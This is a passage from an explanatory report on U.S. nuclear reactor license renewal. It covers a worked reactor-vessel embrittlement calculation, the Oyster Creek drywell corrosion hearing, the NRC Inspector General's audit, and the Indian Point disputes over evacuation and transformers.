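This raises the steel's reference temperature, the measure of brittleness in dispute at Yankee Rowe. The vessel of a pressurized water reactor normally operates at roughly 550°F, so even badly embrittled steel stays tough. But if cold water chilled the wall in a pressurized thermal shock, an existing flaw in the weld could grow into a crack through the wall.

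Section 50.61 of the NRC's regulations, *Fracture toughness requirements for protection against pressurized thermal shock events* (eCFR), sets limits on embrittlement, called screening criteria. The limit is 270°F for plates, forgings and axial welds, which run up and down the vessel, and 300°F for circumferential welds, which run around it. Pressure inside a cylinder pulls harder on a seam that runs along it than on one that runs around it, so a crack in an axial weld is more dangerous.

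Crossing the limit does not mean that the vessel will break. It means that the plant can't continue to operate without further justification.

### The calculation for one weld

The formula in section 50.61 is:

reference temperature = initial value + margin + CF × f^(0.28 − 0.10 log10 f)

The initial value is the steel's reference temperature before the reactor first starts. The margin allows for uncertainty in the data and the method. The chemistry factor, CF, depends on how much copper and nickel the steel contains. The fluence, f, is the number of fast neutrons that have passed through each square centimeter. The formula uses its value, in units of 10^19, at the point where the material receives the most neutrons.

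When f is 1, the last term equals CF, so the chemistry factor is the rise in reference temperature that the formula predicts after 10^19 neutrons per square centimeter.

The following inputs are invented. An axial weld has an initial value of −10°F, a margin of 56°F and a chemistry factor of 180°F, which the rule's table gives for a weld with 0.26 percent copper and 0.60 percent nickel. The fluence is 2.0 at 40 years, 3.375 at 60 and 4.5 at 80. It rises a little faster after year 40 than before, as it might if the plant ran at higher power or with fewer shutdowns.

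The calculation for 60 years uses 3.375, whose logarithm is about 0.528, so the exponent is 0.28 − 0.053, or 0.227. Raising 3.375 to that power gives about 1.318. Multiplying by 180°F gives a rise of 237°F, and adding the initial value and the margin brings the reference temperature to 283°F.

| Years of operation | Fluence (f) | Rise caused by neutrons | Reference temperature | Compared with the 270°F limit |
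|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2.0 | 214°F | 260°F | 10°F below |
| 60 | 3.375 | 237°F | 283°F | 13°F above |
| 80 | 4.5 | 249°F | 295°F | 25°F above |

Most of the damage occurs in the first forty years, which raise the weld's reference temperature by 214°F. The next twenty years raise it by only 23°F, and the twenty after that by about 11°F. The reference temperature still exceeds the limit during the first extension, because it was only 10°F below the limit at year forty. If the weld ran around the vessel instead of along it, the limit would be 300°F, and the reference temperature would stay below that for eighty years.

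The result depends heavily on the weld's chemistry. With the same nickel content but only 0.05 percent copper, the chemistry factor would be 68°F, and the weld would reach about 136°F at 60 years. This calculation would be unlikely to cause problems for the owner of such a vessel.

The result also depends on what the owner knows about the steel. If nobody has measured the copper and nickel, the rule allows the owner to use upper limits from the material's specifications or cautious estimates from similar steel. If neither is available, the owner must assume 0.35 percent copper and 1.0 percent nickel, which makes the chemistry factor 272°F. The example weld would then have a reference temperature of about 369°F at year forty, almost 100°F over the limit, even though the steel was no different. At Yankee Rowe, where nobody had measured the copper in a critical weld, this kind of uncertainty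 was part of the dispute.

The margin of 56°F is twice 28°F, the standard deviation that the rule assigns to the predicted rise for a weld. The owner can reduce this margin if the results from the surveillance samples qualify as "credible" under the rule. Among other requirements, the samples must be of the material that limits the vessel, the results must not be too scattered, and the samples must have been within 25°F of the vessel wall's temperature.

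With credible results, the standard deviation falls to 14°F and the margin to 28°F. If the samples also confirmed the chemistry factor of 180°F, the example weld would have reference temperatures of about 232, 255 and 267°F at 40, 60 and 80 years, all below the limit. In this case, better evidence lowers the reference temperature by 28°F, more than the 23°F that neutrons add between years 40 and 60.

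The samples can also raise the estimate. If the results are credible, the owner has to use them to calculate a chemistry factor for that particular steel, which may be higher than the one in the table. If it were 200°F, the weld would reach about 282°F at 60 years, even with the smaller margin.

The NRC also uses the same prediction of embrittlement, from guidance issued in May 1988, to set safe conditions for normal operation. No American power reactor had run for close to sixty years by then, so there is good reason to check the prediction against steel from the vessel itself.

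### What the owner can do about the limit

Under its original license, the example weld passes with a reference temperature of 260°F. Section 50.61 uses the fluence expected on the day the license expires and requires the owner to update the calculation when asking to change that date. A request to operate until year sixty therefore raises the result to 283°F without any change in the steel.

If the weld's fluence rises evenly between years 40 and 60, it will reach 2.48 in about year 47, and the weld's reference temperature will then cross 270°F. The owner has several options.

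Section 50.61 first requires the owner to take any reasonably practicable steps to reduce the rate at which neutrons reach the weld. Operators can do this by placing partly used fuel, which produces fewer neutrons, at the edge of the core. To keep the example weld below the limit until year sixty, an owner would have to cut its exposure by about 65 percent if they started in year forty, or about 48 percent if they started in year thirty. It is more useful to do the calculation early because later changes can't undo the weld's past exposure.

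If no practicable reduction is enough, the owner must submit a safety analysis at least three years before the weld is due to cross the limit, in this case by year 44. The analysis must identify any changes to equipment or operation that would prevent the vessel from failing, such as warming the emergency cooling water so that it chills the wall less. The director of the NRC's reactor office can then approve operation above the limit for that plant. If the director isn't satisfied, the owner must offer further modifications or better analysis, and can't operate beyond the limit without approval.

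Owners of older vessels can also use a different calculation. The NRC's *Alternate Fracture Toughness Requirements for Protection Against Pressurized Thermal Shock Events* (2010) introduced it because the earlier requirements rested on "unnecessarily conservative" analyses of how cracks grow. A vessel that fails the older test may pass this one without any physical change. That is reasonable if the newer analysis is more accurate, but an owner's chances of running a reactor for sixty or eighty years then depend partly on how the NRC's methods develop.

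The owner can also repair the steel by thermal annealing, in which workers heat the vessel wall to reverse much of the neutron damage and restore some of the steel's toughness. Before annealing, the owner must submit information to the NRC, including an operating plan, a program of inspections and tests for the treated vessel, and an assessment of how much toughness the steel will recover and how it will become brittle again (Federal Register, 1995).

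An owner could also request a shorter extension. Part 54 allows up to twenty years, and a seven-year extension would end about when the weld reached its limit.

The owner can leave some of this until after renewal. It can resolve the analysis by showing that it will manage the aging of the weld, using the requirements of section 50.61 as part of the plan. The Nuclear Energy Institute described a similar approach for aging problems that the NRC was still studying across the industry. An applicant could show that the plant would meet its licensing basis until some date in the extended period and describe feasible options for the years after that, without choosing one in advance.

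This flexibility is well justified because an owner who must choose a remedy in year 25 for a problem expected in year 47 may choose badly. Samples tested in the meantime could show that the weld needs no remedy. But the NRC then has to judge whether an option is feasible years before it would be used, and the owner may find in year 44 that the option costs more than the plant is worth.

### Why the review leaves out a pump motor

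An electric motor that drives an emergency cooling pump is safety-related, so it falls within the scope of Part 54. It may wear out much sooner than the vessel, but it doesn't need an aging management review because it works by moving.

A worn bearing makes a motor vibrate and run hot, and a failing motor may start slowly or not at all. The owner can find these faults by testing the motor, and can repair or replace it in year 12 or year 52, regardless of when the license ends. The maintenance rule covers this work.

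The weld gives no such warning, so the owner has to find its loss of toughness by calculation and by testing samples.

The review still covers the motor's power cable and the supports beneath it, because they are passive. The owner may also have to resolve a time-limited aging analysis for the motor itself, such as a calculation showing that its insulation could withstand steam from an accident at any time in forty years.

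### The decision to renew

Owners don't send the NRC all the work behind an application, but they must keep it where auditors can find it. NRC staff review the application, ask for more information and visit the plant. In an initial renewal, inspectors check a sample of the owner's work selecting equipment for review, and they separately inspect the owner's aging management programs. The NRC plans for a review to take 18 months if there is no hearing.

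Anyone whose interests the renewal may affect has 60 days after the NRC publishes its notice to request a hearing.

Part 54 also requires every renewal application to go to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the expert body that examined Yankee Rowe's vessel. According to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum*, the NRC published a rule in November 2026 that removes this requirement from February 1, 2027, unless the agency receives significant adverse comments. The NRC could still ask the committee to look at a particular application. Without such a request, nobody outside the staff would routinely check the staff's technical judgment on an uncontested renewal.

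A separate environmental review runs alongside the safety review, because the National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the effects of major decisions. The NRC has evaluated some effects once for all plants in a generic environmental impact statement. For each application, it asks the public and other agencies which issues to study, publishes a draft supplement about the site for comment, and then issues the final supplement. A federal appeals court upheld the generic treatment of severe accidents in 2026 (Patel, 2026, *Federal Court Upholds NRC’s Generic Severe-Accident Review for Nuclear Plant License Renewals*). The NRC has also proposed a major rewrite of its environmental rules (Patel, 2026, *NRC Targets Faster Nuclear Licensing With NEPA Streamlining Proposal*).

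Section 54.29 sets out what the NRC must find before it can renew the license. On safety, it must find that the owner has identified the actions needed for aging management and time-limited aging analyses, and that these actions "have been or will be taken". Together, the actions must give reasonable assurance that the plant will continue to operate in accordance with its licensing basis. The renewal must also meet the applicable environmental requirements.

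The finding is narrower than a judgment that the whole plant is safe, and it allows for work the owner hasn't done yet. For the example weld, the NRC could rely on the owner's plan to test more samples, reduce the weld's exposure and submit a safety analysis by year 44. It wouldn't need to find that the reference temperature will stay below 270°F until year 60.

If the review shows that equipment may not meet the licensing basis during the current term, section 54.30 requires the owner to fix the problem under its current license. The renewal review doesn't cover whether the owner does so. For example, if engineers preparing an application discovered that the weld would cross its limit in year 38, the owner would have to address this under the current license and couldn't leave it for the next one.

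The renewed license replaces the old one as soon as the NRC issues it. Its term is the time left on the old license plus an extension of up to twenty years, and the total can't exceed forty years. The NRC has proposed allowing extensions of forty years, according to the American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp*. An owner can apply as early as twenty years before its license expires, so the NRC may approve plans for the example weld more than two decades before the weld reaches the limit.

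Section 50.61 would still apply throughout a renewed term to year sixty, so the owner would need separate approval to run the reactor past the 270°F limit in year 47. The NRC would enforce that limit through continuing oversight. The renewal application would make the owner calculate the weld's condition in year sixty while there was still time to reduce its exposure.

The owner must summarize its aging management programs and the results of its time-limited aging analyses in the plant's safety analysis report. If it later identifies equipment that should have been part of the review, it must add that equipment and explain how it will manage the aging. The NRC can turn an action the owner has promised into a condition of the renewed license. Unless the NRC imposes such a condition or issues another order, renewal does not change the legal status of the owner's commitments (section 54.33).

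## Oyster Creek: a corroded containment under review

The dispute at the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey concerned a steel containment that had already lost almost a third of its thickness in places. The renewal rule covers the aging of passive, long-lived structures like this one, so the case tests how well the review handles the kind of problem it was designed to catch.

The plant's owner, AmerGen Energy Company, applied in July 2005 to keep running the reactor for twenty years after its license expired on April 9, 2009. Six citizen and environmental groups objected. Their case went to an Atomic Safety and Licensing Board, a panel of three administrative judges that hears licensing disputes for the NRC.

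### The drywell and its sand bed

The containment, called a drywell, is a steel shell about 100 feet tall, shaped like an upside-down light bulb, with the reactor inside. If a cooling pipe broke, the drywell would have to hold in the steam and radioactive material. According to the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Initial Decision* (2007), the builders packed sand around the outside of the shell near its base to support the steel where it rises out of the concrete.

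Workers fill a cavity above the drywell with water during refueling. Water leaked through small cracks in the cavity's lining. A trough below should have caught it, but the trough had a defective lip and a blocked drain, so the water overflowed and ran down the outside of the shell into the sand. The drains beneath the sand were also clogged, so the sand stayed wet against the steel. In the late 1980s, nearly twenty years after the plant opened, its owner at the time discovered serious corrosion.

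That owner made its repairs under the original license. Workers cut ten holes through the surrounding concrete, removed the sand, cleaned the steel and gave it three coats of epoxy. They also repaired the trough and cleared the drains. They began sealing the cavity with steel tape and a peelable coating before flooding it, but skipped the sealing in 1994 and 1996.

### How much steel was left

The shell near the sand was originally 1.154 inches thick. Since removing the sand would also remove its support, the owner hired General Electric to calculate how thin the steel could be and still do its job. The plant's licensing basis came to include three limits:

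- The steel in the sand bed region must average at least 0.736 inch.
- A thinner patch is acceptable if it is at least 0.536 inch thick over one square foot and thickens to 0.736 inch within a foot on every side.
- A spot up to 2.5 inches across may be as thin as 0.490 inch.

The first two limits guard against buckling and include a safety factor of two, so the shell could bear twice the stress expected in the worst case considered. The third guards against failure under internal pressure.

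Technicians measure the wall by sending ultrasound through the steel and timing the echo. They took more than 1,000 readings to find the thinnest areas, then marked 19 places on the inside of the shell for repeat measurements. At most of these places, they average 49 readings from a six-inch square. The following results are for the four thinnest places and one thicker place in Bay 17, one of the ten sections of the sand bed region.

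| Place | 1992 | 1994 | 1996 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bay 19, grid A | 0.800 in. | 0.806 in. | 0.815 in. | 0.807 in. |
| Bay 17, grid D | 0.817 in. | 0.810 in. | 0.848 in. | 0.818 in. |
| Bay 19, grid C | 0.819 in. | 0.820 in. | 0.854 in. | 0.824 in. |
| Bay 11, grid A | 0.825 in. | 0.820 in. | 0.830 in. | 0.822 in. |
| Bay 17, grid A (lower part) | 0.941 in. | 0.934 in. | 0.997 in. | 0.935 in. |

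The board subtracted the 0.736-inch limit from the lowest average thickness, 0.800 inch, and concluded that the shell had a margin of 0.064 inch. This was cautious in one respect, because it treated the whole region as if it were as thin as the thinnest six-inch square.

The measurements were less certain. Steel doesn't grow back, so the higher readings in 1996 must largely reflect measurement error. In the lower part of grid A in Bay 17, the average reading rose by 0.063 inch and then fell again, a change almost as large as the entire margin. Readings at the thinnest place varied much less, and the close match between the 1992 and 2006 readings is good evidence that the repairs had worked. But an error like the one in 1996 could conceal real corrosion until the next measurement, so the interval between measurements matters.

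### The hearing

In its application, AmerGen proposed no further thickness measurements in the sand bed region. The company believed it had stopped the corrosion and planned only to inspect the epoxy for damage. The groups' first contention was that it should also measure the steel regularly.

The board agreed to hear this contention, and in April 2006 AmerGen promised to take measurements. According to the Nuclear Information and Resource Service (NIRS), one of the six groups, the company said it would inspect the worst area at the next refueling outage and then once every ten years. The board ruled that the promise settled the original contention but allowed the groups to challenge the new plan. AmerGen later shortened the interval to four years.

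The groups argued that four years was still too long, because nobody knew how corrosive the conditions were or how fast the steel might thin. The board rejected eight of their other contentions because they were late, did not meet its standards for a hearing, or both. These included challenges to the number of places AmerGen would measure, its quality assurance, its analysis of the readings and the way General Electric had derived the limits. The hearing therefore focused on how often AmerGen would take measurements, and the groups had little room to challenge their reliability.

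The board heard testimony in Toms River, New Jersey, on September 24 and 25, 2007. AmerGen presented fifteen witnesses and the NRC staff presented five. The groups had one, Rudolf Hausler, a corrosion consultant whose experience was in oil fields.

The groups pointed out that the cavity had still leaked about a gallon of water a minute during the 2006 outage. AmerGen had also found water in three of the five bottles that collect drainage from the sand bed region. The board answered that the trough's drain could carry about 50 gallons a minute and that inspectors had seen no water on the shell. It accepted AmerGen's explanation that the water in the bottles was left over from old leaks.

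Hausler also doubted the epoxy coating, which was fifteen years old. Estimates of its life ranged from ten to twenty years. He argued that it might contain tiny holes or fail quickly between inspections. AmerGen's coating expert replied that he knew of no similar coating at a nuclear plant that had worn out, except perhaps under water. Inspectors had found the coating shiny and undamaged in 2006, and Hausler acknowledged that he had no evidence of holes.

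The board then considered what would happen if the steel did corrode. It took the fastest corrosion ever measured in the region, 0.039 inch a year, but applied that rate only to the month or so of a refueling outage, when the cavity holds water. The board concluded that the shell would lose at most about 0.0035 inch a year, or 0.014 inch between measurements, which was less than a quarter of the margin.

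The result depends on the steel staying dry between outages. If the shell corroded at 0.039 inch a year all year round, it would lose its whole margin in about 20 months, long before the next measurement. But the wet sand that had caused this rate was gone, and Hausler conceded that leaks from the cavity were the only known cause of the earlier corrosion. The board rejected the contention in December 2007, and had good reason to on the evidence it heard.

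All three judges agreed on that outcome, but one wrote separately that nobody had yet analyzed the shell in its actual condition. General Electric had modeled a shell with a uniform thickness of 0.736 inch, which was originally a forecast of how thin the worst measured area would be by the time of the repairs. Sandia National Laboratories had later estimated a safety factor of 2.15 from the available measurements, but these covered only a small part of the shell, and large areas had no recent measurements or none at all.

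NRC staff had already required AmerGen to build a detailed three-dimensional model of the shell before the renewed term began. The judge wanted the company to test how much the model's results depended on the thickness of the unmeasured areas. He suggested estimating that thickness with something like the contour maps Hausler had drawn from the existing readings. In its decision, the board had called those maps unreliable because technicians had chosen the thinnest spots on the outside of the shell to measure and then ground them flat, making them thinner still. The board had also ruled that using the maps to dispute the plant's limits was outside the scope of the hearing.

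### The Commission and the court

In January 2008 the groups asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to review the board's decision and its many earlier rulings in the case. Before making a final decision, the commissioners asked the board to consider whether AmerGen's planned structural analysis was adequate, a concern one judge had raised separately. The Atomic Safety and Licensing Board responded in October with its *Memorandum* (2008).

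The commissioners rejected the groups' arguments by three votes to one, according to Three Mile Island Alert's *NRC Decision Clears Way for Oyster Creek Nuclear Plant Renewal*. They voted about a week before the old license was due to expire, and the NRC issued the renewed license in April 2009.

Five of the groups then challenged three of the NRC's decisions in the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, which refused to overturn the renewal (Fisher, 2011, *Opinion of the Court*). The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Court rejects challenge to Oyster Creek license renewal* (2011) quotes the judges as saying that they would "not second-guess technical decisions" within the NRC's expertise. They did examine the groups' specific technical claims and found the agency's review well reasoned, according to Justia's *NJ Envtl Fed'n v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Comm'n* (2011). But the ruling is better evidence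 that the NRC considered the objections properly than that its engineering was correct.

The court ruled in May 2011, two months after the Fukushima disaster in Japan. WHYY's *Federal Appeals Court upholds license renewal for Oyster Creek* reported that the court held that the disaster alone did not require a new review, even though the Oyster Creek and Fukushima plants had similar designs.

By then the owner had agreed to close Oyster Creek early. Under a December 2010 deal, New Jersey dropped its demand for expensive cooling towers, which would have reduced the harm to marine life from the plant's use of creek water. The reactor shut down in September 2018, a little over nine years into its twenty-year extension.

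### What the review added

By the time of the hearing, AmerGen had promised to:

- measure the steel in 2008 and every four years after that, both at the marked places inside the shell and at more than 100 places outside;
- complete the three-dimensional analysis before the renewed term began;
- inspect the sand bed drains for blockage, which it agreed to at the hearing as a condition of the renewed license;
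- seal the refueling cavity every time workers flooded it;
- check the sand bed drains for water every day while the cavity was full, and every three months at other times;
- make sure once in each refueling cycle that the trough's drain was clear;
- check two trenches inside the drywell until it found no water in them at two outages in a row.

The thickness measurements are the clearest result of the review, since the application didn't include any. The structural analysis and drain inspections also came from the review. AmerGen might have continued some of the other work anyway, but it was now accountable to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for doing it. NRC inspectors did a follow-up inspection for license renewal in late 2008, according to the agency's list of documents on the plant.

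Credit is harder to assign. AmerGen first promised measurements after the board had accepted the groups' contention, but NRC staff were reviewing the same program at the time. The groups lost their case, but by then AmerGen had given them much of what they had first asked for.

The NRC could have ordered all of this without a renewal application. It had known about the corrosion for years, yet the board's record shows no measurements at the marked places between 1996 and 2006. The application gave the staff and the public a chance to ask why AmerGen had no plans to measure the steel again. When the company measured it in 2006, the thickness was almost the same as in 1992. The extra work confirmed that an old repair was holding and found no new danger.

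### The Inspector General's audit

Less than three weeks before the Oyster Creek hearing, the NRC's Office of the Inspector General issued its *Audit of NRC's License Renewal Program* (2007). The audit called the renewal process comprehensive overall but found that staff reports often did not explain what reviewers had checked.

The auditors chose thirteen applications, including Oyster Creek's, and looked at up to eleven aging management programs in each. They compared what the applicants wrote about operating experience, or lessons from past problems, with what NRC staff wrote in their reports. This gave them 458 passages to judge.

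About 76 percent of the 458 passages had no substantive comment from the NRC. In 159, the staff didn't describe how they had reviewed the program or gave no specific support for their conclusion. Another 191 repeated the applicant's text almost word for word, often without marking it as a quotation. Only 11 passages described a review that went beyond the applicant's information, and none of those were among the 40 about Oyster Creek.

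These figures don't show that the staff skipped three quarters of their work. The auditors chose the applications by judgment, rated the passages subjectively and examined only one of the ten elements of each program. They accepted that reviewers might have done independent work without describing it. NRC staff also told them that some of the repetition came from the agency's own catalog of aging programs, which applicants could copy into their applications.

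But interviews with the reviewers showed that most did not search plants' own records of equipment problems and relied on what the applicant had told them. Some said that the searches took too long or that the databases were too hard to learn. The auditors tried such searches at two sites and needed about five hours at each to learn the system and search the records of three plants. They found several matters worth raising with the owners.

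A search of the database at the Oconee plant in South Carolina during the license review would have given the NRC reason to question the owner's account. The 1998 renewal application said that workers had found and repaired minor failures in the coatings inside the containment. But the database contained 20 reports of degraded coatings between 1995 and 2003, eight of them from before the NRC renewed the license in May 2000. The coatings were still deteriorating in 2004.

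The auditors also found that the NRC had not settled how it would check owners' commitments after renewal. The first inspections were due in 2009, but the agency had not decided how many commitments to inspect. At a meeting in January 2007, one senior manager said that owners had until the end of their original licenses to fulfill their commitments, and another said they should finish two years earlier. A plant could therefore have started its extended term before anyone had confirmed that its new aging programs existed.

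In November 2006, during the Oyster Creek review, NRC staff told current and future applicants with similar drywells to add a program for the parts of the shell that inspectors couldn't reach. Another finding was that the staff did not evaluate whether plants that already had renewed licenses should do the same. So two plants with the same kind of drywell could have different duties just because one had renewed earlier.

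The Inspector General made eight recommendations. They asked the NRC to:

- set standards for writing review reports;
- improve its checks on the quality of those reports;
- clarify when reviewers could take an owner's documents away from a plant;
- standardize reviews of operating experience;
- finish its procedure for inspections after renewal;
- explain that procedure to staff and plant owners;
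- check whether new staff guidance was exempt from the backfit rule;
- reconsider its 1995 position that the backfit rule did not protect renewal applicants from new requirements.

In its formal response of July 2007, the agency disputed the auditors' view that the backfit rule covered applicants. It agreed that the rule generally protected owners with renewed licenses when new requirements concerned equipment that had been, or should have been, part of the review. Because of the disagreement over applicants, the Inspector General addressed the last recommendation to the commissioners rather than to the staff.

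In January 2008, the groups opposing Oyster Creek's renewal and others together asked the NRC to suspend its renewal reviews because of the audit, NIRS announced. Vermont's Department of Public Service told the NRC that it had also been concerned since learning of the findings.

### A record without refusals

By April 2007 the NRC had approved renewals for 48 of the country's 104 licensed reactors without a hearing on any of them, and it was reviewing eight more applications. The audit mentions no refusals, and the NRC is not known to have refused a renewal on its merits since.

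A low refusal rate can't settle whether the review is a formality. Suppose two regulators each receive 50 applications, ten of which have serious gaps, and approve them all. One makes the ten applicants fix the gaps first, while the other never notices them. At Oyster Creek, the NRC approved the renewal only after the owner had agreed to measure the steel.

The count of refusals also leaves out plants whose owners never apply or withdraw before a decision. The Inspector General estimated that an owner spent about two years and $20 million preparing an application, so an owner who doubted that a plant could pass had good reason to stop early. Yankee Rowe, for example, would not count as a refusal, although doubts about its vessel ended its owner's plans for renewal.

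The record shows that an owner who completes the process can expect a license. The risk of refusal may therefore put less pressure on owners than the cost and delay of answering the NRC's questions. A more useful way to judge the review would be to compare applications with the programs the NRC finally approved, then look for aging problems those programs missed. Oyster Creek supports the review on the first measure, but Oconee's coatings count against it on the second.

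## Indian Point: what a renewal review leaves out

The groups that opposed Oyster Creek's renewal were worried about corroded steel, which the review covers. Indian Point had two working reactors on the Hudson River, about 24 miles north of New York City, and many people nearby were more worried about whether they could evacuate after an accident. The NRC does not consider evacuation when it renews a license.

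### The 2005 petitions

In May 2005 Andrew Spano, the executive of Westchester County, where Indian Point stands, asked the NRC to change its renewal rule. The plant's two licenses were due to expire in 2013 and 2015. In July Joseph Scarpelli, the mayor of Brick Township in New Jersey, about 18 miles north of the Oyster Creek nuclear plant, filed a nearly identical petition. Both men wanted the NRC to renew a license only if the plant could qualify for a first license under current standards, an option the agency had rejected in 1991.

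The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Andrew J. Spano and Joseph C. Scarpelli; Denials of Petition for Rulemaking* (2006) sets out the two petitioners' case. Ocean County, which includes Oyster Creek and Brick Township, grew from about 208,000 residents in 1970 to 511,000 in 2000, and Scarpelli said its roads had not kept up. Westchester had grown more slowly, but three of the four counties around Indian Point had not submitted letters certifying their support for the evacuation plan. Spano added that people had expected the plant to close after forty years, since customers had been paying into a decommissioning fund on that assumption. Both petitioners asked whether a new reactor could get a license for the same site today, and they saw no reason to let an old one stay for another twenty years if it could not.

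The NRC denied both petitions in December 2006. Its best argument, which it had also used in 1991, was about timing. If people near Indian Point could not evacuate in 2006, the agency had to deal with that then. The NRC also said that a large population would not necessarily rule out even a new plant, because it weighed population against a site's other advantages. It faulted the petitioners for offering broad statements without technical data.

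The agency went further than it needed to when it said it would be wrong to consider any operating reactor less safe than a newly built one, because an old plant can be safe enough to run without matching a new design.

The petitioners' best argument was that nobody else would ever reconsider the site. Emergency planners take a reactor's location as given and work out how to move people away from it. In its 1996 rule on reactor sites, the NRC said it did not intend to restrict an operating reactor solely because the nearby population had grown more than expected. So if a county's population doubles, planners can revise its evacuation plan, but no one will decide again whether the reactor should be there.

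The timing argument is convincing when an evacuation plan is already inadequate. It is less convincing when a site is acceptable for the seven years left on a license but would be a poor choice for twenty-seven. The NRC's safety review does not assess whether the site is suitable for the longer period.

Spano, his county and two New Jersey environmental groups went to court, with support from New York and Connecticut. In *Spano v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2008), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit considered only whether the NRC had acted rationally and concluded that it had. The court did not decide whether a broader review would make the public safer. Two months earlier, in *Eric Epstein; Denial of Petition for Rulemaking* (2008), the NRC had refused another petition, which asked for a full review of emergency planning at renewal.

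### Excluded subjects

The exclusions come from the NRC's own rules and its explanations of them. The Atomic Energy Act contains no test for renewal, so the agency could include these subjects by changing its rules.

| Subject | Basis for excluding it from renewal | How the NRC deals with it instead |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency planning | Section 50.47(a), under which renewal needs no new finding | Periodic updates, and an exercise with outside authorities every two years |
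| Security | The Commission's explanation of the 1991 renewal rule | Security regulations, inspections and orders |
| Nearby population | The Commission's explanation of the 1996 siting rule | Updates to the emergency plan |
| Storage of spent fuel | Section 51.95(c), which relied on a general finding about storage | Separate storage rules and oversight |
| Present compliance | Section 54.30 | Inspection and enforcement under the current license |

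The NRC added section 54.30 in 1995 because it feared that people would read the renewal rule as requiring owners to prove they were complying with their whole licensing basis. A plant can therefore have open violations when the NRC renews its license.

In a 2005 decision about the Millstone plant in Connecticut, the commissioners said they had excluded emergency planning mainly to limit renewal cases to "age-related degradation unique to license renewal". They had deleted that test from the rule ten years earlier, although the argument about timing still supported the exclusion.

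Outsiders could also challenge the general finding on spent fuel. Massachusetts and California asked the NRC to reconsider the risk of storing fuel in pools, and the agency refused. The appeals court deferred to its expertise, according to FindLaw's *New York v. Nuclear Reg. Comm'n* (2009). But in 2012 New York and other challengers persuaded a different federal appeals court to overturn the NRC's updated finding on storage. The NRC then stopped renewing licenses anywhere in the country for about two years while it wrote a replacement.

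### Turkey Point and the waiver procedure

In 2001 the NRC commissioners ruled on the first renewal of Turkey Point, a Florida plant later licensed to run for up to 80 years. They held that a renewal hearing can be no broader than the NRC staff's own review. The safety part of a hearing therefore covers aging that ordinary oversight does not routinely address, and a judge cannot take up evacuation just because an opponent has good evidence on it. The commissioners also held that anyone who disputes a general environmental finding must ask for a waiver or a rule change. *NRC Staff's Petition for Commission Review of LBP-13-13 in Part* (Turk, Harris and colleagues, 2014) relies on the Turkey Point decision throughout its argument about Indian Point.

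A waiver lets a licensing board consider a subject that a rule would otherwise exclude. The Millstone decision set four conditions, all of which the person asking must meet:

- applying the rule would defeat the purpose for which the NRC adopted it;
- the NRC did not consider the special circumstances when it made the rule;
- those circumstances are unique to the plant, and not common to a large group of plants;
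- the waiver is necessary to reach a significant safety problem.

A waiver request based on population growth would have trouble meeting the second condition, because the NRC considered population growth in 1991, and the third, because many plants have more neighbors than they used to. An opponent would need a more unusual circumstance, such as a new hazard next to one plant that the NRC had not considered. The NRC refused Nancy Burton's request for a waiver in the Indian Point case (*Burton v. United States*, U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, 2009).

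Anyone can also ask the NRC to modify, suspend or revoke a license at any time, under section 2.206 of its rules. The NRC pointed Spano and Scarpelli to this procedure. Riverkeeper, an environmental group, had already used it after the attacks of September 11, 2001, to ask the NRC to make Indian Point's licenses depend on a permanent no-fly zone. The director of the NRC's reactor office refused, and Riverkeeper took the case to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit. In *Riverkeeper, Inc. v. Collins* (2004), the court dismissed the case because it had no power to review a decision of that kind.

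The alternatives therefore offered Spano less than they seemed to. The court in his case accepted that worries about particular plants did not justify a new rule for all plants, but the existing rule would exclude those same worries from a renewal hearing for a particular plant. He could still ask the NRC to take enforcement action, but if it refused, he would get no hearing and could not appeal to a court.

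### How the plant's neighbors entered the environmental review

Population does affect one part of a renewal. The environmental review has to include a study of possible changes to the plant that would prevent severe accidents or reduce their effects, unless the owner has already done one. The value of each change depends on how much harm an accident would do, which depends on how many people and buildings are nearby.

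Suppose a $5 million modification would prevent an accident that has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening each year. Over twenty years, the chance is about 1 in 5,000. If the accident would cost $10 billion, the modification is worth $2 million and fails the test. If it would cost $100 billion, the modification is worth $20 million and passes.

New York State argued that Entergy, the plant's owner, had underestimated the cost of cleaning up after an accident. The licensing board rejected this in 2013, but in May 2016 the commissioners reversed part of its ruling and told NRC staff to reconsider some of the figures, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC calls for re-evaluation of Indian Point data*. Eric Schneiderman, the state's attorney general, called the original figures a systematic undercount, Utility Dive reported. His victory was limited because federal environmental law requires the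 NRC to study plant changes that could reduce the risk from severe accidents, but doesn't require it to order those whose benefits exceed their cost.

Clearwater, another environmental group, tried to bring evacuation into the same review. It argued that renewal could disproportionately affect poor and minority communities near the plant. The board ruled for the NRC staff but said that the environmental study should have considered how emergency measures would affect these communities. The staff appealed that reasoning, and in March 2015 the commissioners agreed that emergency planning did not belong in a renewal case.

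### Active or passive

Even within these limits, the board admitted 16 contentions on Indian Point. The longest argument over a single word in the renewal rule was about electrical transformers.

A transformer changes the voltage of alternating current. The current in one coil of wire creates a changing magnetic field in an iron core, and the field drives a current at a different voltage in a second coil. The basic device needs no moving parts. Some transformers at a nuclear plant supply equipment that the NRC's rules rely on, which brings them within the scope of Part 54, but the rule doesn't include transformers in its examples of parts that need an aging management review or in its examples of parts that don't.

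If the transformers were passive, Entergy would have to review their aging and show that it had a program to control it for another twenty years. New York could then challenge that program at a hearing. If they were active, Entergy could continue its ordinary maintenance, and New York would have no renewal program to challenge.

Part 54 requires the review for parts that work "without moving parts or without a change in configuration or properties". The dispute was largely about the word "properties". The current and magnetic field in a working transformer change many times a second, which could count as a change in properties. But the coils and core stay the same, much as a pipe does while water runs through it.

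The NRC's past practice supported Entergy. In 1997 an NRC official had written to the Nuclear Energy Institute to explain which electrical parts needed a review, and the staff's guidance treated transformers as active. The State of New York argued in its *Reply Proposed Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* that this guidance had come out of discussions between the staff and the industry and did not have the force of a regulation. In November 2013 the board agreed with New York that transformers were passive.

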